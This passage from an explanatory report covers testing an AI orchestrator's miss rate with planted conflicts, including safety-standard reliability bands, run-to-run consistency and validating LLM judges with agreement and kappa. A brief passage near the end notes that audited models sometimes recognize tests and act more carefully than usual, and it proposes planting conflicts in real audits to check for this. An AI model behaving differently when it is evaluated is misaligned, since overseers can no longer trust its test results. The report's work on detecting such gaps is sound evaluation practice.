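| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

These bands give a sense of scale, but passing 299 trials wouldn't make an orchestrator a SIL 2 system. The bands apply only to functions needed at most once a year, and the standard measures those needed more often by dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, relate the bands to random hardware failures, whereas an orchestrator's misses come mostly from how it works. Ladkin (2020) says in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the standard deliberately uses a non-numerical rating for such systematic failures instead of assigning them probabilities. The target also covers the whole safety function, which in an audit would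 include the sub-agents and the human reviewer.

Frequent changes further weaken the comparison. Schäbe and Braband (2015) conclude in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that fixing a component's bugs usually makes it count as a different component, so its old record of safe use can no longer support a reliability claim. By that rule, a new model version needs its own test.

They also show how little a short record proves with the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours before the first overdose, but the standard would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure even for SIL 1.

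A draft third edition of IEC 61508 divides AI software into three classes, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to the first class, and to the second if the developer also meets the requirements of another specification. For the third, it applies only to the hardware that runs the software.

### Running the same case more than once

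An orchestrator may catch a conflict in one run and miss it in the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and calculated outcome consistency as the average of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and four give 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An orchestrator that misses the same hazard in every run would also score 1, because the formula treats five failures the same as five successes.

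Running the same case several times shows whether the orchestrator's misses are random. If they are, running each audit twice and keeping every flag would cut a 20% miss rate to 4%, but a second run doesn't help if the orchestrator always misses the same conflicts. To estimate the miss rate, new cases are more useful than repeats. Running 60 cases five times each gives 300 results, but if every case always comes out the same way, those results provide no more information about the miss rate than running each case once.

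Checking where repeated runs diverge can also help explain missed conflicts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models, including GPT-4.1, on 19 tasks. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the details they gave those tools varied more (0.69). When tool choice was consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it wasn't. Variation in the details made no significant difference to correctness. In 60% of cases, runs first diverged within the first two steps. An orchestrator usually starts by assigning work to sub-agents, so comparing those assignments across runs may show why some runs miss a conflict.

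Some of the variation may come from the model that grades the test. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, had its judge grade the same transcripts three times. For two models, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points across these gradings, about as much as when the agents repeated the whole task (0.7 to 1.2). These differences are small, but an overall score can stay steady while the agent fails different tasks each time.

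### Checking the judge

Code can't reliably decide whether a report explains a conflict, so a company will probably use another model to grade many of the results. That model needs testing too, and if a third model grades that test, the problem repeats. At some point, people have to check a sample of the grades themselves. In a test with planted conflicts, the grading model's task is at least easier than the orchestrator's, because the grading model can see the right answer.

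Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, $P_o$. Since two graders would sometimes agree by chance, many studies use Cohen's kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations by coding agents, defines it as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

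A judge can score well on either measure and still miss hazards. Each row below describes a hypothetical judge on 1,000 cases. In the first two rows, experts find 20 severe hazards and no other problems. In the third, they find 10 severe hazards and 290 minor problems, and the judge only has to say whether each case has a problem.

| What the judge does | Agreement | Kappa | Severe hazards caught |
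|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a hazard | 98% | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Reports ten, five of them correctly | 98% | 0.32 | 5 of 20 |
| Catches 280 minor problems, raises ten false alarms, and misses every severe hazard | 97% | 0.93 | 0 of 10 |

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a pattern close to the first row. Judges often agreed because they called nearly everything safe, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was sometimes near zero. When violations are rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so a low value doesn't prove that a judge is useless. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a single judge had a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation and about zero for two others.

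The problem in the third row comes from combining common minor failures with rare severe ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A company should therefore measure separately how many severe misses its judge catches. Even catching 30 out of 30 would show only that the judge catches more than about 90%.

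The result also depends on which experts set the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A fairer comparison uses the experts' agreement with each other as a benchmark. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did this with five experts. On one question, the judge's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.77, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts.

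Using more judges may not fix a shared bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges approved answers more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven of their sets with graded scales.

An imperfect judge also weakens the bound from a test in which it finds no misses. If the judge detects only a fraction $t$ of the orchestrator's misses, the upper bound becomes about $3/(tn)$. With 299 trials and a judge that detects 80% of misses, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. The release check that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch of conversations. With a judge that detects the same fraction of misses, the bound would be about 4.5%.

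To estimate $t$, the company could take reports that flag a conflict correctly, delete or soften the flag, and see whether the judge still passes them. People should also read some of the reports that the judge passed, because any unrecorded misses will be among them. When Zhang and colleagues inspected some of their judge's verdicts, they found three passes for reports that flagged a discrepancy other than the planted one.

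### What the test can't show

Planted conflicts may be easier to catch than real ones. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), AI judges found most of the false statements researchers had planted in medical reports, but undercounted planted omissions when a report had more than one. A test that plants only contradictory numbers, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, could therefore overestimate how well an orchestrator handles a hazard that a report leaves out.

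Planting can also leave accidental clues, as it did in the logs Xu and Gao examined, so the company should check whether a simple classifier can pick out the altered files from superficial features such as their dates. Test audits will usually be much smaller than real ones, since no company is likely to run 299 tests on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation. Replaying past audits in which somebody later established the truth would be more realistic, but few such audits exist.

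The orchestrator may also recognize the test, as audited models sometimes do, and search for contradictions more carefully than usual. The company could check for this by planting a few conflicts in real audits and having the harness track them, so that someone can remove them before anyone acts on the report. Even if the orchestrator caught 30 out of 30, its miss rate in real audits could still be as high as 9.5%, so this check can reveal only a large difference between its performance in tests and in real audits.

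Finally, a good test result may not hold after a change to the model, the prompt or the harness. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions without changing their meaning lowered some models' success rates. They used only one harness for each benchmark and warn that another could give different results. A change in how a company uses the system can matter as much. Schäbe and Braband describe how guidance software reused from the Ariane 4 rocket failed on the first flight of Ariane 5, which had a different flight path and greater horizontal acceleration.

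The company should therefore fix the version of every component it can and repeat the full test after any major change. Zhao suggests lighter monitoring between full tests. A monthly check with 30 new planted conflicts would have a 96% chance of finding at least one miss if the miss rate had risen to 10%, but only a 45% chance if it had risen to 2%.
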